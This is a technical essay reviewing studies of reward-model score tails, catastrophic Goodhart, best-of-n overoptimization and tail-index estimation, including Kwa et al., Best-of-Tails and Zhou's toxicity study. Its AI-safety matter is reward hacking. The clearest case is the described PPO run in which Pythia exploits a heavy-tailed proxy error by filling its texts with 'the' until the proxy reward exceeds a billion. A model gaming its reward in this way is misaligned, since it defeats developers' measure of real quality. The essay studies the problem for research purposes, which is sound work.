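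For comparison, if the base policy's scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from it could raise the average score by up to $\sigma\sqrt{2 \times 13.35} \approx 5.2\sigma$. The sequence from the search would match that gain only if $\sigma$ were below 0.004. To gain one point of average reward per nat, a sequence this improbable would need a score above 1,300.

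Kwa and colleagues correctly conclude that the search did not find the kind of output that makes catastrophic Goodhart possible. However, the figure of 13.35 nats applies to one particular text, not to high scores in general. The KL divergence needed to reach a high score depends on the combined probability of all texts that reach it. Any single long text is improbable, even if the model often writes similar ones. If a model gave each token of a typical 133-token text a probability of about 37%, the text's log-probability would be about −133, yet the model would routinely write texts like it.

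The search also selected for high scores regardless of how probable the text was. A heavy tail requires scores that are high relative to how rare they are. There may be texts that score 2.2 and are far more probable than the one the search found.

The search also tested only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. It tried three candidates at each of 133 positions, which is 399 replacements per iteration, or about 400,000 in 1,000 iterations. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible sequences at more than $10^{2000}$. For 133 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, the number is about $10^{599}$, which is still far too many to search exhaustively. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart in some situations, and they suggest stronger optimization methods as future work.

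The low score is more informative than the KL calculation. Even guided by gradients, the search reached only about 1.9 points above the average. Under the logistic formula used with human comparisons, that lead would mean people choose the text over an average one 87% of the time. If Starling gave enormous scores to strings that are easy to find, this search would have had a fair chance of finding one.

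### From scores to errors

All these measurements are of the proxy reward $U$. There was no gold reward, so the claim that the errors $X$ are light-tailed is an inference from the light-tailed scores.

If $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent, the inference is sound. Let $m$ be the median of $V$. At least half of all outputs have a true reward of $m$ or more, and any of them with an error above $x - m$ scores above $x$. Therefore

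$$P(U > x) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X > x - m).$$

If $X$ and $V$ are independent, a heavy tail in $X$ would also appear in $U$. If they are not, a low true reward can offset a large error in the score. Suppose that one medical answer in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake that the reward model doesn't detect, and that the harm from these mistakes follows a power law. The scores $U$ could look ordinary, but $X = U - V$ would have a heavy tail because $V$ is sometimes extremely low.

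Kwa and colleagues consider such cases unusual, but whether they are right depends on what $V$ stands for. If $V$ is how much people like a short answer, extremely low values may well be very rare, and the inference then works even without independence. Such values may not be so rare if $V$ stands for the harm that an answer causes.

Errors hidden in this way don't produce catastrophic Goodhart, though, because optimization doesn't favour dangerous answers that score no higher than safe ones. The theorem depends on the tail of $U$, so $U$ is the right quantity to measure when judging whether the theorem applies. The tail of $X$ matters for judging how badly the reward model can misjudge an output.

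The text found by the search is so improbable under Llama that it is almost certainly gibberish. People would hardly ever choose it over a normal answer, so its true reward must be very low and its error much larger than its score of 2.2 suggests.

Random tokens show the error more directly, because practically all random strings are equally worthless. $V$ is therefore nearly constant, and the differences between scores are nearly all error, so the tail of the score $U$ is also the tail of the error $X$. On this reading, the random-token test is the closest Kwa and colleagues came to measuring the error's tail, and it gave the ambiguous result for Starling. They put less weight on it because Llama is a more reasonable base policy than one that writes random tokens. That is fair for the theorem, since no developer starts from random text, but the result leaves open how Starling's errors behave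 on text unlike anything it was trained on.

The evidence for light tails in realistic text therefore comes from one reward model, one chat model and 16,000 short texts with strange openings. A flaw that affects one text in 50,000 would probably not have appeared in that sample. Kwa and colleagues write that open-source language reward models seem to be light-tailed, which is a broad claim for so little evidence. They are more cautious about future sources of reward, which they think could have heavy-tailed errors because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

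### Adding a heavy tail on purpose

In response to reviewers, Kwa and colleagues added two experiments with artificial errors, which show the effect a heavy tail would have had. In the first, they drew independent values of $V$ and $X$ and simulated best-of-n with $n$ up to 65,536, repeating each setting 100 times. $V$ had twice the standard deviation of $X$ (except where $X$ had infinite variance), so differences between ordinary outputs were mostly real differences in quality.

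With normal errors, the true reward of the selected output kept rising as $n$ increased. When the errors were lognormal or followed a Student's t distribution with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it usually rose at first, then began to fall at an $n$ between about 100 and 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

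In one case, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for the true reward, the paper puts the peak at around $n = 100{,}000$, with a decline after it. That exceeds the largest $n$ the paper gives, so one of the two figures must be wrong or very approximate. Still, the peak came so late that an experiment with $n$ up to 1,000 would have shown only improvement, despite the power-law errors.

In the second experiment, they trained the language model Pythia 1B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy was that reward plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty during training to steer the divergence towards a target. Kwa and colleagues consider this one of the set-ups where catastrophic Goodhart is likely.

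Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than usual. Later its texts consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. This shows that a model can find and exploit a heavy-tailed error during training, at least when the error is as easy to discover as one based on the count of a common word. Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

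### Why overoptimization happens anyway

If reward models are light-tailed, something else has to explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that depend on the true reward. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features in the reward model that people dislike. The Reddit summaries that kept repeating "pls halp" would fit this description, because the phrases that earned a high score also made the summaries worse.

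Kwa and colleagues measured tails on two open reward models, but the falling gold scores in the argument came from OpenAI's models. They mention that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors, and that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones. They did not measure dependence, which would have required a gold reward.

Later data support their explanation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* examines six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Each scored 10,000 answers per problem for 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with correct and incorrect answers treated separately. In a summary of the results for mathematics problems in three settings, wrong answers' scores had a larger variance than correct answers' scores in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and setting. For example, the variance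 for one Skywork model on grade-school problems was 7.5 for wrong answers and 2.2 for correct ones.

Since $V$ has one value for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones, the variances of the scores within each group are also the variances of the error. The error therefore depends on whether the answer is correct, whatever the units of $V$. In about 71% of the individual cases, correct answers scored higher on average, while the scores of wrong answers varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, this combination makes best-of-n improve at first and then get worse, even without a heavy tail.

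The decline is easy to miss in an average. For the same Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% with 32 candidates to 39% with 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 5% on the problems where overoptimization occurred. Part of that fall is due to selection, because the group contains only problems on which accuracy declined.

Kwa and colleagues suggest designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people prefer, so that high-scoring outputs don't tend to be worse. For the six models above, that would mean reducing the spread of scores among wrong answers, which may be easier than removing all errors.

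### No repeat on newer reward models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 measurement on a reward model from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues created their heavy-tailed rewards artificially, by transforming scores or adding random noise. *Best-of-Tails* estimates a different quantity, an index for how scores thin out below a fixed ceiling.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* has the right kind of data, with current reward models and checked answers, but doesn't estimate a tail index. It does test how well several standard distributions fit the scores. For wrong answers scored by the smallest Skywork model, the test accepted a normal distribution on 23% of problems, a skewed normal on 43%, and a skewed Student's t, which can have power-law tails, on 35%. These rates don't distinguish light tails from heavy ones, because the test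 measures fit across the whole distribution and not just at its upper end. The published fit statistics also imply that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers, so the top 1% would be three answers.

The closest thing to a modern tail measurement is in Li, Qian and Mou (2026), *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They wanted to predict the best score among many samples from only a few, which requires an assumption about the tail. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, and scored them with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Each set of scores comes from a single partial answer, whereas the 2024 sample mixes scores from different starting points.

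The full distributions were not quite normal, but the top 20% of scores closely followed the upper part of a normal curve. On a quantile plot, the fit had an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.9957 for one partial answer and 0.9989 for the other. Quantile plots give a high $R^2$ to almost any smooth distribution, so these values are weaker evidence than they seem. If $R^2$ here is the squared correlation of the plotted points, a large sample with an exponential tail would give about 0.98, and one with a power-law tail of index 0.20 would give about 0.87. The reported values are higher than both, so the tails do look lighter than exponential within the range covered by 5,000 samples. Histograms for nine more partial answers showed a similar pattern.

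Li and colleagues also describe the asymptotic tail as strictly well-behaved, which no sample of this size can establish. They treated the reward model's score as the final measure of quality, so their result, like the 2024 result, is about $U$ and not $X$.

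## Tail estimates for single prompts in the Best-of-Tails study

*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsiang Hsu, Eric Lei and Chun-Fu Chen of JPMorganChase, estimates a tail parameter, κ, for each prompt and uses it to set how strongly a selection rule favours the highest-scoring responses. The reasoning is that best-of-n is safe for some prompts and risky for others, and that the distribution of scores can help tell them apart.

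### The Hill formula below a ceiling

The method first scales the proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1. It assumes that close to the ceiling, the gap between a scaled score $r$ and 1 follows

$$P(1 - r \le u) \approx u^{1/\kappa}.$$

To estimate κ, it sorts the scores of $n$ responses from highest to lowest and applies the Hill formula to the reciprocals of the gaps, which gives

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{1 - r_{(k+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}.$$

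The estimate uses the top $k = \sqrt{n}$ scores from $n$ responses. With 1,024 responses, it uses the top 32 and has a standard error of about 18% of κ.

For the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote 4,096 responses to every prompt. For AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, a Pythia model wrote the responses. The main text also gives 4,096 per prompt for this set, but the appendix gives 12,600. An OpenAssistant model (1.4 billion parameters), a Gemma model (2 billion), a Llama model (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion) scored the responses. The experiments drew up to 1,024 responses at a time from these pools and averaged the results over ten trials.

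### A large κ means a short tail

Hsu and colleagues call a prompt heavy-tailed when κ is large, which is almost the opposite of the usual meaning. In standard terms, a tail of this form has $\xi = -\kappa$, so it always ends at an upper limit. The table assumes the formula holds over the whole range from 0 to 1.

| κ | ξ | Average score | Share scoring above 0.9 | Share scoring above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
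| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.83 | 63% | 40% |

A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum. The first row's distribution, which is light-tailed in the paper's terms, has the tail closest to exponential, and the last row's has the furthest.

A real power law would probably produce a small κ estimate. Suppose the unscaled scores have the tail $x^{-3}$ from 1 upwards and the researcher sets the ceiling at 1,000. Nearly all scaled scores are then below 0.01, and the expected estimate from 1,024 responses is about 0.002. The method would treat this prompt as one of the safest for aggressive selection.

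The choice of ceiling also affects the estimate when scores are normal. With 1,024 scores, the expected estimate is about 0.23 if the ceiling is 4 standard deviations above the prompt's average, 0.14 if 5 above, and 0.05 if 10 above. The algorithm divides scores by a maximum reward, but the paper doesn't explain how to choose that maximum when a reward model's scores have no natural limit. If all prompts share one ceiling, κ will be larger for prompts with higher average scores, even when every distribution has the same shape. Preference training leaves these averages partly arbitrary, so some of the differences in κ between prompts may be arbitrary too.

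Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that it varied widely. Sampling noise of 18% would not explain this, so the distributions probably differ between prompts. But the variation is not evidence of power-law errors, because the model behind κ gives every prompt a bounded tail and the estimates use only the proxy score.

### True and proxy reward up to 1,024 responses

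The adaptive rule draws one of the $n$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights

$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores, and $\kappa_0$ is usually the median κ over all prompts. As κ falls towards zero, $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the weights become exponential, $e^{r/\lambda}$, which behaves like best-of-n when $\lambda$ is small. As κ grows, $\alpha$ approaches 2 and the weights become linear in the score. Linear weights are the paper's version of a cautious rule from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). That paper proves that best-of-n overoptimizes when $n$ is large and that the cautious rule does not get worse with more compute.

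The study compared the rules as $n$ rose from 1 to 1,024. The true reward was correctness for the questions with checkable answers, and the score of another learned reward model for AlpacaFarm.

| Rule | Proxy reward as $n$ rises | True reward as $n$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | keeps rising | rises, then falls |
| Cautious rule | levels off early | levels off early |
| Adaptive rule | rises above the cautious rule | peaks above the cautious rule, without a marked fall |

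Hsu and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but it varied across the 40 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. On competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, the adaptive rule did better than all the others. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model, it only matched best-of-n, and on grade-school mathematics with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model, it was close to the cautious rule. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of accuracies, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

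Hsu and colleagues write that best-of-n consistently overoptimized at large $n$. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on mathematics with reward models that saw both the question and the answer. However, they stopped at 256 responses and used different reward models from those Hsu and colleagues used.

### Whether κ tracks error

κ is calculated from proxy scores alone, so the adaptive rule's success doesn't show that κ measures how wrong the reward model is. The theory behind the method represents that error separately, by its root-mean-square over the base policy's responses, and this value need not grow with κ.

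The theory does give a different reason for caution when κ is large. If most responses already score near the maximum, selection can hardly raise the proxy reward. When κ is 5, the average score is 0.83, so even perfect selection by score gains at most 0.17. Such a small gain does not justify moving far from the base policy at any given level of error.

κ does not measure whether the reward model's scores are accurate. For example, a model might solve one mathematics problem correctly nine times in ten, with the correct answers all scoring close to 1. On another problem, it might make the same tempting mistake nine times in ten, and the reward model might give that mistake the same high scores. Both problems would have the same κ, even though the reward model is badly wrong about the second.

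Like other tail estimates, κ can change while the ranking stays the same. If a developer squares every gap, so that a score of 0.9 becomes 0.99 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.75, the estimated κ exactly doubles, but best-of-n makes the same mistakes.

The adaptive rule may also do well simply because it applies little selection pressure. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the value in one of the paper's tests. With many responses to choose from, linear weights then select almost exactly as best-of-2 would. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the setting for a prompt with the median κ, the rule selects almost exactly as best-of-3 would. Drawing 1,024 responses instead of 100 changes practically nothing in either case. A rule with so little selection pressure would avoid most overoptimization even if κ carried no information about errors.

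The cautious rule may also be weaker than it should be. The printed algorithm scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The exact solution of the paper's objective instead subtracts a constant from every score and discards responses whose weight would be negative. The two procedures are equivalent for exponential weights but not for linear ones. In the example with uniform scores, the exact solution would choose from at most the top 20% of responses, whereas the printed rule still often picks from the lower half. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the cautious rule levelled off earlier than its objective requires.

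A fairer test would compare the adaptive rule with one that uses the same intermediate $\alpha$ for every prompt, or with the same adaptive rule after shuffling the κ estimates among the prompts. If κ tracks error, either change should lower the true reward. The study compares the adaptive rule only with best-of-n, exponential weights and linear weights. It also varies $\kappa_0$, but this shifts $\alpha$ for all prompts at once. A more direct check would be whether the true reward under best-of-n declines more on prompts with a large κ, and the study already has the true rewards needed for this.

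### Small samples and several peaks

Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses. With 50, the formula uses the top 7, and the estimate has a standard error of about 38% of κ. For a prompt with the median κ, one standard error moves $\alpha$ from 1.5 to about 1.4 or 1.6. That is tolerable for a selection rule but not for a measurement of the tail.

The convergence rates in the appendix don't support its claim that estimating a tail index takes fewer samples than estimating a full distribution. The appendix compares the tail index's error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, with the error of a typical density estimate, which shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$. But the method sets $k = \sqrt{n}$, so the tail index's error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower. This doesn't make the density estimate better, because the two errors measure different things.

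The other limitation is that a distribution with several peaks can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose that most of 1,024 responses have gaps of 0.5 or more, and a small group of correct answers has gaps between 0.09 and 0.11. With 32 correct answers, the estimate of κ compares the correct group with the best of the others and is about 1.6. A 33rd correct answer lowers it to about 0.1, because the estimate then compares correct answers only with each other.

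### Other descriptions of single-prompt scores

Peaks of this kind seem to be common on mathematics problems. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, plotted the scores that a Tülu 3 reward model gave to 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school problems. They described each prompt's scores as a mixture of two normal distributions with different averages and spreads, and reported the same pattern for all three reward models they used.

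Best-of-Tails suggests that preference training may cause the two clusters by teaching the model to separate preferred from rejected responses. On mathematics problems, the clusters might also simply be correct and incorrect answers. The paper cites the central limit theorem to explain the normal shape, since a network's output is a sum of very many terms. This is a weak argument for the tail, because those terms depend on each other and the theorem is least accurate far from the average.

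In such a mixture, almost all responses with high enough scores come from the wider cluster, even if its average is lower. For example, 90% of responses might have scores with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% might have average −1 and standard deviation 2.

| Responses scoring above | Share from the wider cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 96% |

The earlier data on six newer reward models suggest that the wider cluster often consists of wrong answers. If it does, best-of-n will select almost only wrong answers once n is large enough.

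Best-of-n did badly in the setting where Faria and Smith plotted these scores. With 1,024 responses per problem, it got 74.3% of the grade-school problems right, compared with 86.3% for a majority vote that ignored the reward model. They also report that its accuracy began to fall at a smaller number of responses with this general-purpose reward model than with one trained for mathematics. So overoptimization can occur when the scores look light-tailed, although 1,024 responses per prompt provide little evidence about scores that occur less than once in a thousand responses.

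*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) estimates the distribution of scores for each prompt without assuming a particular shape, to decide which prompts should get more responses under a fixed budget. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model and three sets of prompts, the distributions were mostly smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. The paper therefore uses kernel density estimates, which place a small normal curve at each observed score and average the curves.

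The kernel estimate worked better for allocating responses than fitting a single normal or skewed normal distribution. It had the best median win rate in 29 of 36 cases in the main comparison, though often by only a few percentage points. This suggests that a single normal curve misses something about the scores, but it doesn't show whether what it misses is in the upper tail.

A kernel estimate can't settle that question either, because beyond the highest observed score it falls off like the normal curves that compose it. The main experiments used 90 responses to estimate each distribution. With that many responses, the standard rule sets the width of each curve to about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the scores. The estimated density therefore drops to almost nothing within about one standard deviation above the highest score, however heavy the real tail is.

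Raman and colleagues found that, for most prompts, ArmoRM's scores for responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a strong left skew, with a long tail of low scores and many scores bunched near the top. They explain that adaptive allocation helps little with such distributions because spreading the responses evenly is already close to optimal. When scores bunch close to the ceiling, κ is large, so what *Best-of-Tails* calls a heavy tail may be a left skew.

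### Pooling prompts with different spreads

All three studies describe each prompt separately, so they avoid the heavy tails that pooling can create from light-tailed data. The earlier example used exponential errors, but pooling normal scores can have the same effect if their spread differs between prompts, because most of the extreme scores then come from the prompts with the widest spread.

Suppose each prompt's scores are normally distributed with mean 0, and one over the variance follows a gamma distribution across prompts with shape 2.5 and mean 1. About 90% of prompts then have a standard deviation between 0.67 and 2.1. The pooled scores follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with $\xi = 0.2$.

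| Share of responses scoring higher | One prompt with standard deviation 1 | All prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 9.7 |

A fit to the pooled scores would correctly find a power law, but that power law would not apply to best-of-n, which selects among responses to a single prompt. Real prompts can't have unlimited spreads, so the pooled power law would fail for extreme enough scores, but a sample of ordinary size might not include any.

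Pooling also makes a sample look larger than it is. In this example, the prompt with the widest spread of scores among 500 would typically have a standard deviation of about 4. That prompt and a few others would supply most of the highest scores, so the fit would mainly describe those few prompts. A standard error that counts every high score as independent would be much too small.

Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting each prompt's average score and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling. This requires many responses per prompt, because an extreme score also inflates the standard deviation used to scale it. With 16 responses, no standardized score can exceed 3.75, so a heavy tail within each prompt would disappear from the pooled data. With 1,024 responses, the limit is about 32.

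## A pre-registered test of tail-index estimates on toxicity scores

A researcher who tries several samples, scales and thresholds can easily get a striking tail index by chance. Zhou proposes fixing the rules before fitting the tail, and tests this on toxicity scores. The study is a single-author preprint. It has no gold reward, so it can measure only the tail of the scores, not of the scorer's errors, but most of its checks would also apply to reward-model errors.

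Four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each continued 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic language. A classifier called Detoxify gave each continuation a probability of being toxic. Each model produced one continuation per opening, so the tail is pooled over prompts. Sampling excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability at each step, so some of the rarest outputs could not appear. High scores here are bad, so a developer training a model to be less toxic would push it towards low scores.

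### The five checks

Zhou asked whether two models can have practically the same average toxicity, and the same average over their worst tenth, but different tail indices. If they can't, the index adds nothing to those simpler numbers. A pair of models has to pass five checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same average | the 95% interval for the difference in average log-odds lies within ±0.10 |
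| Same worst tenth | the 95% interval for the difference between the averages of the top 10% lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | at least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Good fit | the Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model |
| Stability | moving the threshold by 2 percentage points either way changes each index by less than 0.05 |

A pair that passes all five checks counts as different if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

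The first two checks require positive evidence that the models are alike. An ordinary significance test would not provide it, because with little data such a test often fails to detect even large differences between models. The tolerance of 0.10 is strict, corresponding to a change in toxicity probability from 0.003 to about 0.0033.

Zhou reports fixing this design before the full runs but names no public registry, so readers cannot verify the order of events. The plan lists tolerances in log-odds, even though Zhou intended to use probabilities in the main analysis and switched only after seeing the full results.

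### Where the figure of 1,570 comes from

Each index has the standard error given earlier, about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ exceedances. The variances of two independent estimates add, so if the indices are similar, their difference has a standard error of

$$(1+\xi)\sqrt{2/n}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimates are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. Setting $\Delta$ to at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

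$$n \ge \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times (1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\xi = 0$ and $\Delta = 0.10$, this is about 1,570 exceedances per model. If the tail is the top 5%, that takes 31,400 prompts, slightly more than the 30,000 that Zhou used. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many. The required number also grows with $\xi$, to about 5,700 exceedances when $\xi = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.10$.

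These figures are minimums. Belzile and Davison (2026) give the same standard error in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* but warn that the estimates can have a large bias in small samples.

### A pilot that was too small

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the Qwen model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The top 5% contained only 100 continuations. The index, fitted to probabilities, was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference fell to 0.009.

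Zhou suggests that a naive analyst would have published the pilot result. But that result was clearly uncertain, since the standard error of the difference was about 0.26 and the two 95% intervals overlapped widely. The more useful lesson is that with 100 exceedances, passing the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the data depart from a fitted distribution, is weak evidence of a good fit. All the pilot fits passed easily, with p-values of at least 0.61, but with the full sample Qwen's p-value fell to 0.08 and the other three models failed.

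### Scores near a ceiling

The full sample gave very different indices for probabilities and log-odds:

| Model | Probability, top 5% | Log-odds, top 1% | 95% interval for log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

Zhou blames the high indices in the first column on the ceiling at 1, and sketches a proof that a cluster of scores at a ceiling distorts the fit. But the proof implies an index near −1, so it can't explain values near +1. It does explain the index of −1.01 for the probabilities in Mistral-Nemo's top 1%, where 14% of the scores were above 0.9. Raising the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% of the same scores changed the index from 1.21 to −1.01.

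The positive values probably come from the low end of the probability scale, where most continuations scored. In that range, equal steps in log-odds multiply the probability by a roughly constant factor. Log-odds of −6, −4 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 0.0025, 0.018 and 0.12, each about seven times the one before. An exponential tail in log-odds therefore looks like a power law in probability until the scores get close to 1. There the ceiling determines the shape, since log-odds of 2, 4 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998.

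Zhou's comparison changes both the scale and the threshold. The threshold change cuts the exceedances from 1,500 to 300, which makes the fit test easier to pass. Only Mistral-Nemo has a like-for-like comparison. In its top 1%, the fit failed for probabilities and passed for log-odds, so changing the scale helped there.

All four estimates are compatible with log-odds that have a normal tail, even though two of the intervals lie entirely below 0. Strictly, a negative index means that the log-odds have an upper limit, but Belzile and Davison point out that normal data also produce a negative index in practice, because their tail approaches its limiting shape so slowly. Near the top 1% of a normal distribution, the index is about −0.13.

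### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

Zhou next compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, and their indices differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals. No pair passed at any other threshold. The top-3% result failed the stability check, and Zhou treats it as an example of threshold-fishing, which means trying several thresholds and reporting the best one.

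The numbers make this result less clear. Zhou writes that Qwen's index changed by more than 0.05 in both directions, but the reported values are 0.008 at the top 3% and −0.004 at the top 1%. So the failure must have come from the top 5%, where more of the body of the distribution counts as tail. Chance is not a very convincing explanation either. If two models have the same index and the fit is good, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time at a single threshold, and at most 3% of the time at any of five thresholds. At the top 1%, the estimates still differed by 0.095. These two models may really have slightly different tails over this range.

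The stability check is also noisy. Estimates at nearby thresholds can differ by chance even though they share much of their data. Even if both tails exactly followed a generalized Pareto distribution with an index near 0, a pair would fail the check at the top 3% about half the time, mostly because the top 1% has so few observations.

No better rule for choosing the threshold is available. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 rules and found none entirely satisfactory, because the body of a distribution usually turns into its tail gradually. When they applied 14 methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution to the same rainfall records from Padua, the estimated tail indices ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, a wider spread than the difference of 0.10 that Zhou set out to detect. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that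 relying on a single threshold gives misleading estimates of uncertainty.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the severity of 21 open models' errors on 10,000 questions, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. The paper reports that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different tails when people did the scoring, compared with 31 when language models did. It compared tails by how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases, a measure borrowed from earthquake statistics. This differs from the tail index $\xi$, which is 0 for all exponential tails, even those with different rates.

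Wang chose a separate cut-off for each model and required only 30 errors above it. With these cut-offs, larger models tended to have heavier tails. The correlation between size and rate was −0.56, leaving out models that use only some of their parameters at a time. With a cut-off of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, meaning larger models tended to have lighter tails. Wang explains this by saying that one choice describes the tail and the other the body, but a conclusion that reverses with the cut-off is hard to trust.

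The figure of 85 pairs is also puzzling. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and the human raters scored only about 35 answers from each model. With so few answers, the 95% intervals should overlap even for the highest and lowest rates from human scoring, 1.27 and 0.72.

### The verdict and its weakness

None of Zhou's six model pairs passed every test, so the study rejects the claim that tail shape distinguishes these models. But only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was close enough on both averages to compare. Their tail-index estimates differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances makes two more pairs comparable, but their estimates differ by only about 0.05 and 0.04.

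To find out how often the rule detects true differences, Zhou applied the two final criteria to simulated samples with known indices. With about 1,500 exceedances per model, the criteria detected a difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but one of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The second figure is low because the estimated difference has to exceed 0.10, and about half of the estimates fall below that when the true difference is 0.10.

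The actual test was even weaker because its final verdict uses the top 1%, which has 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the study's own minimum of 500. At that sample size, the intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than about 0.22, so the rule would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 6% of the time. The stability check also can't be done at the 99th percentile, because it requires raising the threshold by 2 percentile points, which would put it above the 100th.

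Zhou acknowledges choosing the top 1% after seeing the results, because it was the only threshold where all four fits passed. Zhou argues that such departures from the plan made a positive finding less likely, so the negative verdict is conservative. They protect against a false positive, but they also make a negative result less informative. Zhou appropriately concludes only that the study detected no sufficiently large effect in the one comparable pair, not that no effect exists.

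### A scorer the distribution did not fit

Zhou also scored the same continuations by how improbable their tokens were, on average, under the Qwen model. This score has no ceiling, but the generalized Pareto distribution still failed the fit test for every model at the top 5%, 3% and 1%. The fitted indices, between −0.35 and 0.13 at the top 5%, therefore mean little.

The highest-scoring texts included computer code, website boilerplate and leftover end markers, so the tail mixed several kinds of text. Reward models may have the same problem if their largest errors come from several unrelated flaws. The failures at the top 1% give some support to the earlier log-odds fits, because they show the test can reject a bad fit with only about 300 observations.

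### Whether log-odds are the true scale

For a classifier, log-odds are a natural choice because they have no ceiling. The network computes them before a final function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. Reward models trained on preferences usually output a score without that last step. Zhou notes that the 2024 measurement on Pythia and Starling avoided the ceiling problem by using raw rewards.

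But a good fit doesn't make log-odds the true scale, and Zhou doesn't claim they are the only or best choice. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, found that the tail index for North Sea waves also depends on the scale. It was −0.12 for wave height and 0.11 for its square, and neither 95% interval included 0. Both scales have a physical meaning, because the drag force on an offshore structure is proportional to the square of the wave height. The estimated height that waves exceed once in a hundred years was 14.7 metres using wave height and 16.3 metres using its square.

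Wadsworth and colleagues treat the scale as uncertain and estimate a power transformation together with the tail. Their predictions of extreme waves therefore account for that uncertainty, but a developer can't use the method to determine which scale matters for training a language model.

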